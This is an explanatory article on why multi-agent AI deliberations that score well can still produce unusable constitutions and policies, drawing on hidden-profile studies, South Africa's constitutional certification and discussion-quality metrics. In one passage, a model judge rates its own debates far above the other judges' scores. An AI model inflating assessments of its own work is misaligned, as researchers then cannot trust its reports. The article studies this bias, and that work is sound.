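# Why good discussion among AI agents can still produce unusable rules and policies

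## What is a policy artifact, and when is it unusable?

A policy artifact is a text, such as a constitution, a policy or a set of rules, that comes out of a deliberation and that somebody intends to apply. In a deliberation, several participants give reasons, answer one another and reach a joint result. Legislatures, company boards and citizens' assemblies have long worked this way. Researchers now also have groups of AI agents deliberate, for different purposes. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, asked whether language models can draft law for situations that existing law never anticipated. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built agents that speak for individual people in policy discussions. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let agents write rules for a game while playing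 it.

Such a session produces a transcript and a document, which can differ greatly in quality. The participants may reason carefully, stay polite and weigh every side, and still write a document that nobody could put into force.

An AI agent here is a language model that has a role and instructions and that speaks or acts over several turns. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* defines the term more broadly, as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. Agents in a drafting session mostly talk. Each usually has a persona, which is a character or viewpoint it is instructed to represent.

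The word "constitution" can refer to two kinds of document. The constitutions that agents draft in a session set rules for whatever community or organisation the session is about. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) use "AI constitution" for a document in which a company sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its models. Their two examples are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Employees of those companies wrote most of the text, and the companies use it in training.

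### How a drafting session runs

Ricaud and Galushko's procedure is a good one to follow from start to finish. It opens with a brief. The agents learn that they have a virtual world to live in and that they are writing the constitution of an AI nation there. The brief demands negative rights (freedom from interference), positive rights (claims to receive something), protections for vulnerable groups, and obligations with "red lines" that no one may cross. Five debaters take part: an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian and a Global Digital Rights Expert. A Secretary with no position of its own keeps the record. In half of the sessions an authoritarian opponent, the "Hegemon", joins them. One language model plays every part. The work then goes through five phases:

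1. Each debater writes three or four articles without seeing anyone else's. The Secretary pools them, removes duplicates and strips out the names.
2. Each debater reacts to the anonymous pool. The Secretary maps where they agree and where they clash, and writes a summary.
3. Each debater reads the summary and makes a final argument.
4. The Secretary drafts the constitution, in two to four articles of three to five numbered points.
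5. Each debater votes for or against every point and gives reasons. The Secretary counts the votes.

The Secretary drafts the constitution from the summary and the final arguments, with an instruction to compress, and never receives the opening proposals. A provision from the first phase therefore reaches the constitution only if the summary or a final argument includes it. In the vote that follows, debaters can oppose a point but cannot add one.

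Anthis and colleagues structure their sessions differently. Each agent first interviews the person it represents. The agents then discuss in rounds, sending one message each per round, and a drafting agent called the Policy Writer produces a new draft after every round. The agents don't vote, and when they divide a budget among four priorities, their instructions forbid them to accept or reject a proposal on the represented person's behalf. The Policy Writer is instructed to make real changes at each revision, usually moving at least one priority by ten percentage points or more unless the group clearly favours the current draft. This gives it much more influence than a note-taker would have.

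Some procedures called deliberation involve little or no deliberation. Niranjani and colleagues start six agents in a game with a blank constitution. Every ten turns, each agent may propose up to two amendments. The agents then decide by majority vote, without a debate phase in which to exchange reasons, and the adopted rules bind play from then on. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), agents standing in for lawmakers never interact directly. Each submits a fixed position that follows its lawmaker's recorded vote, and a mediating model revises a joint statement over five rounds based on the agents' feedback.

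A drafting session could deliver a finished document that the group never agreed on, depending on the rule for ending the session. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes simple voting, in which each agent has one vote, and approval voting, in which each agent lists every solution it could accept. If the agents reach no decision before the last permitted round, the first agent's solution stands.

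### Five ways a document can fail

Suppose a retailer asks a group of agents to write rules for the AI agents that handle its refund requests. The retailer asks for rules that set a spending limit, require a record of each decision and give customers a way to appeal.

The draft may lack a required rule, which is a provision that the brief, the law or the situation makes necessary for the document to do its job. For example, the agents hand in a draft with no appeal route. This failure is easy to overlook because reviewers have no sentence to object to, and voting on each clause does not reveal a missing one.

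A policy can cover a subject but get the rule wrong. Under the draft, agents must erase refund records after thirty days, but the retailer is legally required to keep them for years. Anyone who checks only whether the draft has a clause on records will miss the error.

Two rules may conflict. For example, one clause requires an agent to pay any refund under $50 immediately, and another forbids any payment before a human approves it. Each is sensible enough on its own, so debaters who vote point by point can approve both.

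A rule is also unusable if nobody can apply it. "Every customer has a right to due process" sounds like it gives customers a way to appeal, but it doesn't specify who hears the complaint, how to decide it, or what remedy the customer gets if they win. A workable rule specifies who must do what, when it applies, who decides, and what happens after a breach.

Finally, the text may depart from what the group agreed, as when the debaters settle on a limit of $50 and the drafting agent writes "a reasonable limit". Finding this failure requires checking the document against the transcript. The resulting rules may be good, but they lack the group's authority. "A reasonable limit" is also inoperable unless somebody has the job of deciding what is reasonable, so one sentence can fail in both ways.

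This list overlaps with an older one from legal philosophy. Lon Fuller argued in 1964 that rules count as law only if they meet eight conditions, which *Declaring Law* (2025) sets out: they must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, fairly stable, possible to follow, and administered in keeping with their purpose. These conditions rule out conflicting rules and many inoperable ones. They do not cover missing rules, because they apply only to rules that exist, and they do not address whether a text matches the agreement behind it.

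### Process quality and outcome quality

Process quality is how good a discussion is, judged from its transcript by criteria such as whether participants justify their claims, answer objections and treat one another with respect. Political scientists have built instruments to score it. Outcome quality is how good the result is, judged apart from the discussion. Anthis and colleagues point to a similar distinction in research on organisations, between the perceived fairness of a procedure and the fairness of its outcome.

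Calling a document unusable requires a standard that does not depend on what the participants raised or preferred. Anthis and colleagues had each simulated person rate, from 1 to 5, how far the final policy represented their perspective, and judge whether it contained the one rule they most wanted. These questions are reasonable for measuring representation, but they still judge the policy by what the participants wanted. If nobody thought of appeals, everyone can be content with a refund policy that has none, and even a unanimous vote would not reveal the omission.

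South Africa applied such a standard to its constitution. The negotiators who ended apartheid had deadlocked over who should write it. The outgoing government and other minority groups wanted to help shape the framework, while the liberation movements insisted that only elected representatives could write the text. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) describes their compromise. An elected Constitutional Assembly would draft the text, which would have to comply with principles the negotiators fixed in advance, and an independent arbiter would check that it did.

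The Assembly's process had many strengths. All but one of the parties in Parliament took part throughout, experts advised, the public sent in submissions, and the Assembly published successive drafts. About 86 percent of its members voted for the result, more than the required two-thirds. Objectors complained that the Assembly had ignored submissions and at times lacked transparency. The Court answered that such complaints, even if well founded, were irrelevant because its task was to compare the text with the principles. It called the text "a monumental achievement" but refused to certify it on the basis of that comparison.

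The Constitutional Court rejected only eight clauses. *The certification process*, the Court's own short history of the case, mentions failures to entrench agreed fundamental rights and to protect the independence of watchdogs such as the auditor-general, as well as a reduction of provincial autonomy. The parties agreed on changes to all eight clauses, the Assembly approved an amended text five weeks after the ruling, and the Court certified it that December. So a document can be mostly sound and still be unusable as it stands, which is one reason to say exactly which rule fails and by what test.

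### Three outside standards

With a list of requirements, such as the South African principles, a reader can calculate a draft's coverage, which is the share of required rules it contains, and identify the missing ones. It helps to write the list before drafting starts, as happened in South Africa, so that nobody can trim it to fit the result.

A list still needs interpretation. The Constitutional Court warned that certification meant much more than checking off provisions. One principle required the constitution to protect "all universally accepted fundamental rights", and the judges had to work out which rights those were because there was no finite list. When a clause had two reasonable readings and only one complied, they adopted the compliant one, so a stricter reader would have found more failures in the same text.

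A list also cannot establish that the rules are wise, and the Court said that judging their wisdom was none of its business. A list doesn't cover anything its writers forgot, and a coarse one is easy to satisfy. For example, a draft could meet the four headings of Ricaud and Galushko's brief with a single clause under each.

Performance is a different kind of standard. Someone puts the rules into force, in a simulation or a trial, and measures what happens. Niranjani and colleagues do this with a stability score,

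S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C),

where P is productivity, V is the share of agents that survive to the end of the game and C is harm, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare groups that have a constitution with groups that have none. A test like this can reveal whether rules change behaviour, which no amount of reading will establish. It can also expose clauses that looked fine on paper but that no one is able to carry out.

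A trial's results hold for the conditions of that trial, so Niranjani and colleagues also changed the game's incentives and ran it again. Rules for rare events may never come into play. For example, a month of refunds without an attempted fraud does not test the fraud clause. The score also reflects the values of whoever chose its weights. In the formula above, a gain of 0.2 in productivity adds 0.10, which more than makes up for a fall of 0.3 in survival. A rule set could score well and still treat some of its members badly.

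Expert review can find problems that neither of the others can. A lawyer who reads the retailer's draft may know the law on keeping records, notice that two clauses conflict, and ask about a situation that the brief never mentioned. But a clean review proves little, because experts disagree, have preferences of their own, and can miss things. Their advice may also be ignored. The South African Assembly had an independent panel of constitutional experts to advise it, according to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to the Constitutional Assembly*, but its text still failed certification. The panel may have overlooked the defects, or the politicians may have overridden its advice.

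### Missing rules and deliberate silence

Some gaps are deliberate. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, point out that constitution-makers often face constraints that lead them to leave matters open. They may use vague wording or a "by law" clause, which, in the paper's account, marks a subject as constitutional but leaves almost all the substance to future legislators. The retailer's agents could do the same with "the finance director sets the refund limit each quarter", which leaves the number open but makes clear who will set it. A draft that never mentions a limit doesn't show that the number was left open on purpose or who will set it.

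The Constitutional Court allowed a provision that met the principles to defer its details to the legislature in this way, as long as the text itself contained the criteria that the principles demanded. The chapter on the Public Service Commission failed that test. The principles required the constitution to safeguard the Commission's independence, but the chapter did not set out the Commission's powers clearly enough for the judges to tell whether it did. If a rule is required to be in a document, leaving it out is a failure even when the drafters do so deliberately and with good intentions.

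Vague wording is harder to classify, because a deliberate compromise and a careless omission can look identical on the page. If a policy allows refunds up to "a reasonable limit," the transcript may show whether the agents debated the limit and chose to let a manager set it, a decision the wording records poorly, or never discussed it.

Deferring a decision also requires a body that can make it later. South Africa had a legislature to fill in the details, and courts that could strike down legislation that fell short of the constitution. A simulated community of AI agents has no such body unless the brief supplies one or the draft creates it. Without one, a clause that leaves the penalty for "later determination" postpones the question indefinitely, and nobody can apply the rule.

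## Does good discussion produce good rules when people do it?

The expectation that good discussion leads to good decisions comes from deliberative democracy, a school of political theory which holds that a decision's authority depends on the discussion behind it. Its best-known argument, from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is that people who must justify a proposal have to offer reasons that others could accept, and anyone may challenge a false premise. The better argument should therefore win, whoever makes it. On this view, as *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) explains, participants who have to justify their positions should argue more rationally, learn more from one another and appeal more often to the common good.

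The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that members of a varied group notice different problems and think of different solutions, so together they can find answers that none of them would reach alone. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) draws on her work to claim that deliberation helps people find good answers only if it brings in diverse perspectives. In the retailer's case, a lawyer knows how long the company must keep refund records, and a complaints clerk knows what customers usually appeal about. A discussion could bring both facts into one policy.

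Habermas's argument depends on participants responding to reasons, and Landemore's depends on them saying what they know. A third view, proceduralism, needs neither condition because it holds that a fair procedure has value whatever decision it produces. People who disagree deeply about what counts as a good policy can still accept a decision because each had an equal say in it. The strictest version holds that there is no standard outside the procedure for judging a decision, just as the result of a fair lottery is fair whoever wins.

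Fair procedures also have practical benefits. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) lists several advantages of group decisions besides their quality, including legitimacy, commitment and better implementation. Staff may follow a refund policy more willingly, for example, if they helped to write it. But if the policy has no rule on appeals, a clerk who receives one still won't know what to do, however fair the procedure was.

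### How a sensible discussion misses the best option

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested whether group members tell each other what they know. Psychologists now call the kind of task they used a hidden profile. In such a task, members can identify the best option only if they pool facts that they hold separately.

One of their illustrations can be applied to the retailer. Three managers must choose between refund rules A and B. Eleven equally important facts bear on the choice, seven in favour of A and four in favour of B. Every manager knows all four facts for B, but the facts for A are spread among them.

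| Manager | Facts for rule A | Facts for rule B |
|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |

Each manager has three facts for A and four for B, so each arrives preferring B. One opens with a reason for B. The others recognise it, agree, and add another. Everything they say is true, relevant and polite, and they choose B unanimously. If they had read out their full lists, they would have found A ahead, seven facts to four.

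This can happen even if nobody argues for a favourite. Suppose each manager mentions any given fact with probability 0.3. A fact that only one manager knows has a 0.3 chance of coming up, while a fact that all three know has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, because it stays out only if all three fail to mention it. On average the discussion will contain 4 × 0.66 ≈ 2.6 facts for B and 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 ≈ 2.5 facts for A. If the managers were more thorough and mentioned each fact with probability 0.5, A would lead by about 3.9 to 3.5. Stasser and Titus expected a second bias, because people more easily recall facts that fit their preference and feel that they ought to argue for it. That bias would also favour B here, since all three managers prefer it.

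In the experiment, students met in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. All three had four bad points. When every member read the complete profiles, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A. In other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, although the members together had every fact. Only 18 percent of those 38 groups chose A, even though the researchers had told all participants that their information might differ.

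Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions. In one version of the task, 61 percent of participants preferred B before the discussion and 75 percent did afterwards. All seven groups that found A despite the split information included at least two members who had favoured A before the discussion.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with split information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information (cited in Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024, *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*). Nicholson and colleagues report from the same meta-analysis that decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of their unique information the members pooled, and at 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on such information. Squaring these correlations shows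 that pooling accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in decision quality and discussion focus for about 6 percent.

Talking more about facts everyone in the group already knows does not have the same benefit. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

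Group members may not notice during a discussion whether it is leading them to a good decision. Sharika and colleagues gave groups of three to six people a hidden-profile task about hiring a university lecturer, and 23 of the 44 groups they analysed chose correctly. Successful and unsuccessful groups talked for about equally long. How closely members' heart rates moved together predicted success more accurately than their ratings of how well their team had worked.

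### Why hearing the facts is not enough

Pooling more information is not enough if people don't use what they hear. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants worked alone. They first received partial information and then read the record of a discussion in which every fact came up, but they still hardly ever found the best option. The suspected cause is that people judge information more favourably when it agrees with what they already prefer.

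Repeating facts can sway people even when it adds no new information. A manager who already knew all the facts for B, and counted each fact only once, would learn only facts for A from the meeting. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, found that people do not count this way. Their participants listened to descriptions of applicants for a shared flat. One applicant had six good points and two bad, and another had three of each. Without repetitions, listeners rated the stronger applicant at about 60 out of 100 and the weaker one at 46. When the weaker applicant's good points were repeated more often than the stronger one's, the weaker applicant's rating rose to 56, level with the stronger one. Other listeners, who were explicitly warned to disregard repetitions, rated the weaker applicant at 60 and the stronger at 55.

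A vote at the end does not make up for information that people haven't shared. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All of them know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each knows a different piece that points to innocence. The full evidence therefore favours the suspect by three to two, but each person sees two pieces for guilt and only one for innocence. All three lean towards guilt, so they convict, even if their votes are weighted by confidence.

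Groups can do better if they change how they talk. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which some groups exchanged facts about the options before stating preferences, while others stated preferences first. Of the facts-first groups, 40 percent chose the best option, compared with 7 percent of the others. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* and found that dissent before the discussion also made good decisions more likely. Stasser and Titus had expected the same but did not find it in their smaller experiment.

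Some changes that improve decisions make the discussion less pleasant. In research that Nicholson and colleagues review, groups whose norm was to criticize ideas outperformed groups whose norm was to seek consensus. Groups with a devil's advocate also made better decisions, but their members reported more personal friction. Someone who rated these discussions by their harmony could therefore give a higher rating to the group that made worse decisions.

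### What researchers measured in citizen deliberation

Experimenters build a best answer into hidden-profile tasks. Most political questions have no such answer, so researchers who study citizen deliberation often measure changes in participants' opinions and knowledge instead.

Baccaro and colleagues brought 122 students together in Geneva in 2012 to discuss whether foreign residents should have the right to vote and stand for office. They compared three ways of opening a discussion. In some groups, each person began by taking a position and justifying it. In others, people began by only introducing themselves, and a moderator asked them not to take positions yet. The remaining groups discussed values, principles and facts for about forty minutes before taking positions.

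Groups that began with introductions changed their opinions most, by an average of 1.8 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.0 in groups that began with positions. They also had the poorest discussion, with 16 percent of their contributions containing no claim, relevant fact, question or attempt to reframe the debate, compared with 7 percent in groups that began with positions. They learned nothing measurable about the subject, while groups using the other two formats made significant gains on a test of factual knowledge. Members' opinions also moved strongly with the views others in their group held beforehand, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of pressure to conform.

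The better discussions produced more learning. They failed to produce better outcomes only if success means a change of opinion, and Baccaro and colleagues doubt that it should. Participants filled in a recommendation form at the end, but the researchers analysed opinions, knowledge and speech rather than the recommendations.

Opening with positions led to well-argued discussion in Geneva but to poor choices in the facts-first experiment's hidden-profile task. The two results don't directly conflict, because the Geneva question had no correct answer and nobody had split up the relevant facts among the participants. Still, a format that makes people justify themselves well may also commit them early to a view they would have abandoned if someone had mentioned a missing fact.

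A study of Citizens' Initiative Reviews, which began in Oregon, surveyed 318 participants in fifteen reviews between 2010 and 2018. In each review, twenty to twenty-four citizens spend four or five days examining a ballot measure and then write a statement for voters, with key findings and arguments on both sides. Participants who rated the analysis as rigorous and the discussion as respectful were more satisfied and more confident that they had learned enough to decide, but their ratings did not predict how much they changed their minds. Confidence of this kind is weak evidence of quality, since people can't tell that they lack a fact nobody mentioned. The three managers who chose rule B, for example, would probably have said they knew enough.

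Flechtner cites these two studies as evidence that respectful, well-run deliberation can fail to improve what people know or how well they reason. The studies support this claim less than the citation suggests, because in both, better discussion went with more learning. One study tested that link and the other reported it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers a possible reason why results vary, which is that different notions of argument quality are associated differently with the outcome of a deliberation. A researcher who scores justification may therefore reach a different conclusion about whether good discussion improves the outcome than one who scores relevance.

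Writing a text together may help people learn. Baccaro and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment on nuclear energy in which some groups ended with a secret ballot and others had to agree on a common statement. The groups that wrote a statement learned more. Texts from citizen panels can also inform people who were not in the room. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) examines thirteen experiments on Citizens' Initiative Reviews to see which voters gain knowledge from a panel's findings. This comes closer to testing a document than surveying its writers does, but the findings only have to inform voters, while rules also have to settle who does what.

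### From choosing to drafting

The drafters of a constitution have to think of the provisions themselves rather than choose from a fixed set of options. A provision that only one member sees a need for is much like a scattered fact supporting rule A. The experiments do not test this comparison directly. Real drafters also have advantages over students in a laboratory, who meet once, briefly, and have little at stake.

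A failure to share information is unlikely to explain why South Africa's Constitutional Court rejected the eight clauses, since every drafter could read the principles that the text had to meet. Drafters can know a requirement and still write a clause that doesn't meet it, either because they interpret the requirement loosely or because they compromise on wording that departs from it.

The parties had agreed to the Court's review before drafting began, so the review was part of the fair procedure. This answers the objection a proceduralist might raise, that judges should not overrule an elected assembly.

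Ginsburg and Dixon describe gaps that drafters leave on purpose. A fair count of human failures would exclude these gaps where the text assigns the decision to somebody and no requirement forbids deferring it.

People often fail to choose the best of several fixed options, and how often they fail depends heavily on the set-up. When information was split among members, 18 percent of Stasser and Titus's groups chose the best option, compared with 52 percent of the groups that Sharika and colleagues analysed. There is no comparable figure for written rules. The South African judges examined only one constitution and had none from a worse discussion to compare it with, and the studies of citizen deliberation did not count how many required rules each group wrote down. People can discuss a matter well and still omit something essential, but this research does not measure how often that happens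 when they draft rules.

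## How is the quality of a discussion scored?

To find out whether good discussions produce good documents, researchers need to score the discussion and the document separately. Most scores for discussions come from political scientists, who developed them for parliaments and citizens' assemblies. Language models can now apply several of these scores to transcripts.

### The Discourse Quality Index

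Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, turned Habermas's account of good argument into a coding scheme, the Discourse Quality Index. Coders read a transcript one speech at a time and score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or should not decide. They skip clarifying questions and off-topic remarks. The scheme omits one of Habermas's requirements, sincerity, because coders can't observe whether speakers mean what they say.

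Suppose the retailer's agents are discussing refunds, and an agent with the persona of Ben, a fraud investigator, has proposed that a human approve every payment. Another agent replies:

> We should pay refunds under $50 at once. Customers on tight budgets can't wait weeks for their money, and quick payment saves them from having to borrow. Ben is right that fraud is a risk, so a human could check any customer's third claim in a month.

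A coder might score this reply as follows.

| Category | Scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0–1 | 1 | Nobody prevents the speaker from talking |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | 2 | One reason, with a complete link from quick payment to less borrowing |
| Content of justification | 0 = group interest, 1 = neutral, 2 = common good | 0 and 2 | The speaker appeals to the interests of one group, and it is a disadvantaged one |
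| Respect for groups | 0–2 | 1 | No praise or criticism of the customers |
| Respect for others' demands | 0–2 | 1 | No praise or criticism of Ben's proposal |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | 3 | The speaker accepts Ben's point about fraud |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | 2 | A compromise on the matter under discussion |

Content of justification can receive two codes because concern for the least advantaged counts as an appeal to the common good, even when it also serves a particular group. Another coder could reasonably give level of justification a 3 by treating the check on third claims as a second demand with its own reason.

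Steenbergen and colleagues tried the scheme on a 1998 debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons and found 56 speeches with a demand. To get a single index, they added up the level of justification, respect for groups, and one point for any appeal to the common good. The refund reply would score 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 out of 6, about the same as the average speech in that debate. They left out participation and constructive politics because every speech scored the same on each. They also left out respect for others' demands because speeches that scored well on the other categories tended to score worse on that one. Later researchers have chosen other combinations, so two studies that report this index may have added up different categories.

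The reply would get the same scores even if paying without a human check were illegal, because coders don't assess the substance of an argument. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research has not established thresholds for high and low deliberative quality, so a score is useful mainly for comparing one discussion with another.

### AQuA, an automated score

Trained coders need a lot of time to score speeches by hand. *AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) automates the scoring of online comments. Flechtner describes AQuA as an automated variant of the Discourse Quality Index, but it uses a different, longer list of twenty indicators, including sarcasm and storytelling.

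AQuA is a language model with twenty small add-on modules. Each module predicts the score from 0 to 3 that a trained coder would give a comment on one indicator. Behrendt and colleagues trained the modules on comments from the Facebook pages of four German news outlets. They based each indicator's weight on how strongly the coders' scores for it correlated with lay readers' judgements of which comments enriched the discussion. AQuA multiplies each predicted score by the indicator's weight, adds up the results and rescales the total to run from 0 to 5.

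Proposing a solution has the largest weight, at 0.40, followed by justification at 0.29. Respect has almost no weight, at 0.01, and asking a genuine question has a negative weight of −0.07. Some weights are based on very little data. Referring to another user's personal characteristics has a weight of 0.21, which Behrendt and colleagues call surprising, but coders found such a reference in only one comment in the data.

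These weights matter when the task is to write rules. A comment with top marks only for relevance, justification and proposing a solution would score about 3.3. The question "Who will hear a customer's appeal?", with top marks only for relevance and for being a question, would score about 1.6. When Behrendt and colleagues applied AQuA to Europolis, a discussion among European citizens about migration and climate change, the three lowest-scoring contributions were all questions. Under the Discourse Quality Index, coders would skip the question about appeals because it contains no demand. Yet that question could improve the refund policy more than another well-argued proposal, because it could lead the agents to notice a missing rule.

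### Counting replies and reasons

Speakers can justify their own proposals well without responding to anyone else's. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Jang, Min and colleagues, mostly at KAIST in South Korea, therefore added a reciprocity score to three indicators from the Discourse Quality Index. A turn scores 1 if it engages with a specific earlier point and 0 if it ignores the other participants. The refund reply scores 1 because it takes up Ben's point about fraud.

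Jang and colleagues also counted the distinct reasons each participant gave for each side. The refund reply contains one reason for quick payment and one for human checks. Of the transcript measures described here, this count comes closest to what mattered in the hidden-profile experiments, where groups chose better when members contributed information the others lacked. But a high count doesn't mean the participants have covered the subject. Ten different reasons for paying quickly would raise the count but wouldn't help the agents write a rule on appeals.

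### The Deliberative Reason Index

The Deliberative Reason Index is a measure of whether people who agree about an issue's considerations also agree, to the same degree, about what to do. Researchers calculate it from surveys rather than from a transcript. Before and after the discussion, each participant privately rates some 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a handful of policies. In the version that Flechtner uses, the formula is

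DRI = 1 − (2 / N) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

- i and j are two participants, and Σ means adding up the results for every pair.
- N is the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for a group of n people.
- Cᵢ is participant i's list of ratings for the considerations, and Pᵢ is the same person's ranking of the policies. Cⱼ and Pⱼ are the lists of participant j.
- ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares how two people order the same items. It is 1 if their orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
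- The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, whichever correlation is larger.

Suppose managers X, Y and Z have gaps of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The average gap is 0.3, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. The table shows correlations that would produce these gaps, along with two other groups. In each pair of numbers, the first is agreement on considerations and the second is agreement on policies.

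| Group | X and Y | X and Z | Y and Z | Average gap | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Same policies, unrelated considerations | 0.1, 1.0 | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.0, 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Z disagrees with X and Y on both | 0.8, 0.9 | −0.7, −0.6 | −0.6, −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The managers in the second group rank the policies identically, but their views on the considerations have almost nothing in common. X may favour quick refunds to save staff time, Y to help poor customers, and Z out of distrust of human reviewers. The group scores −0.8, even though its members would vote unanimously. In the third group, Z opposes the policies that X and Y favour, so there is no consensus. The group still scores 0.8 because its members disagree about the policies about as much as one would expect from their differences over the considerations.

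Flechtner gives the score's range as −1 to 1, but it can fall below −1. If two people agreed on every consideration but ranked the policies in opposite orders, their gap would be 2 and the formula would give −3. *Deliberative Reason Index* (Niemeyer and Veri, 2022) gives a version that has the same problem and also depends on group size. It divides the average gap by a theoretical maximum, which is about 0.67 for three people and approaches 1 for large groups. This version would give the three managers in the worked example a score of about 0.1 instead of 0.4. The two versions converge as groups get larger, but scores for small groups are comparable only if the researchers used the same version.

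*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) applied the index to 19 forums and found that it rose in 16. One was a citizens' jury on a controversial road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Before the discussion, the jurors agreed more about the considerations than about what to do with the road. The researchers attribute this to misleading claims from both sides of the public debate. The jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. In a separate Swedish study, two groups that deliberated improved, while a control group that only completed the surveys did not.

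Conformity could also raise the score, if group pressure moved people closer to agreement on both considerations and policies at the same time. Niemeyer and colleagues think this is an unlikely explanation for their results, because participants answered in private and those who continued to disagree on both considerations and policies also became more consistent.

The index also depends on which statements the researchers put in the survey. If a survey about refunds has no statement about appeals, the managers can ignore appeals without lowering their score.

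### How far judges agree

A model judge is a language model that scores a transcript or a document. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) describes an early example, in which GPT-4 scored statements from video discussions on whether they justified a claim, added something new and moved the conversation forward. The researchers checked its scores against those of human annotators.

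Jang and colleagues gave their judges more detailed instructions. The prompt describes the model as an expert coder and provides the issue, the two competing positions, the discussion so far and one turn to score. It then defines each score. For example, a 2 for justification means "one complete reason with linkage". They used a separate prompt to get a list of the participant's distinct reasons.

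Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 630 turns from debates among agents running on a third model, GPT-6-sol. The researchers also tried GPT-6-sol as a judge, but it gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the other two judges averaged 1.95. The researchers excluded GPT-6-sol's scores from their main results.

Researchers usually report agreement between judges as a kappa, because a simple percentage can mislead. If two coders each mark 90 percent of speeches "not applicable", they will agree on most speeches even if they choose at random. Kappa corrects for this:

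κ = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the share of cases on which the coders agree and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The House of Commons debate shows why correcting for chance agreement matters. The two coders agreed on 89.3 percent of speeches when scoring respect towards demands, and on the same percentage when scoring respect towards counterarguments. Kappa was 0.84 for demands but only 0.56 for counterarguments. Counterarguments were rare, so the coders would have agreed on about 76 percent of speeches by chance, compared with about 31 percent for demands.

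Jang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives less weight to a disagreement between 2 and 3 than to one between 0 and 3. They compared the two model judges on all 630 turns, and two members of their own team scored 105 of those turns without seeing the judges' scores.

| Measure | Kappa between the model judges | Kappa between the human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.27 | 0.19 |
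| Common good | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Respect | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Reciprocity | 0.71 | 0.28 |

The model judges agreed fairly well on whether a turn was respectful and whether it answered someone, but poorly on how well its claims were justified. The two human annotators agreed no better on justification, with one giving an average of 1.36 out of 3 and the other 2.39. A discussion's score could therefore depend more on who scored it than on what the participants said. The two coders of the Commons debate reached an unweighted kappa of 0.62 for justification, but both had helped to design the scheme. The Commons speeches may also have been easier to tell apart than short turns written by a single model.

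Comparisons between scores from the same judge are more trustworthy than the absolute scores. Both annotators and both model judges scored justification lower in the last round than in the first, even though their absolute scores differed.

High agreement would not prove that the judges are right, since they may make the same mistakes. Flechtner cites research on a "shared illusion", in which model judges agree because they respond to the same surface features and miss the substance. Averaging the scores of several judges reduces random errors, but not errors they share.

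### One discussion, two drafts

Suppose the retailer gives the same transcript to two drafting agents. One writes a policy with a $50 limit, a record of each decision and a way to appeal. The other writes "a reasonable limit" and leaves out appeals. The discussion gets the same scores in both cases because none of these instruments uses the policy. Coders and model judges score the transcript, and the Deliberative Reason Index is calculated from the participants' survey answers.

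Flechtner classes that index as a measure of outcome quality because it captures a discussion's effect on the participants' views. But the outcome it measures is a pattern of agreement among people. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that a good measure of deliberative reason should not consider the substance of a decision. A group could therefore score close to 1 and still produce a policy that nobody can apply.

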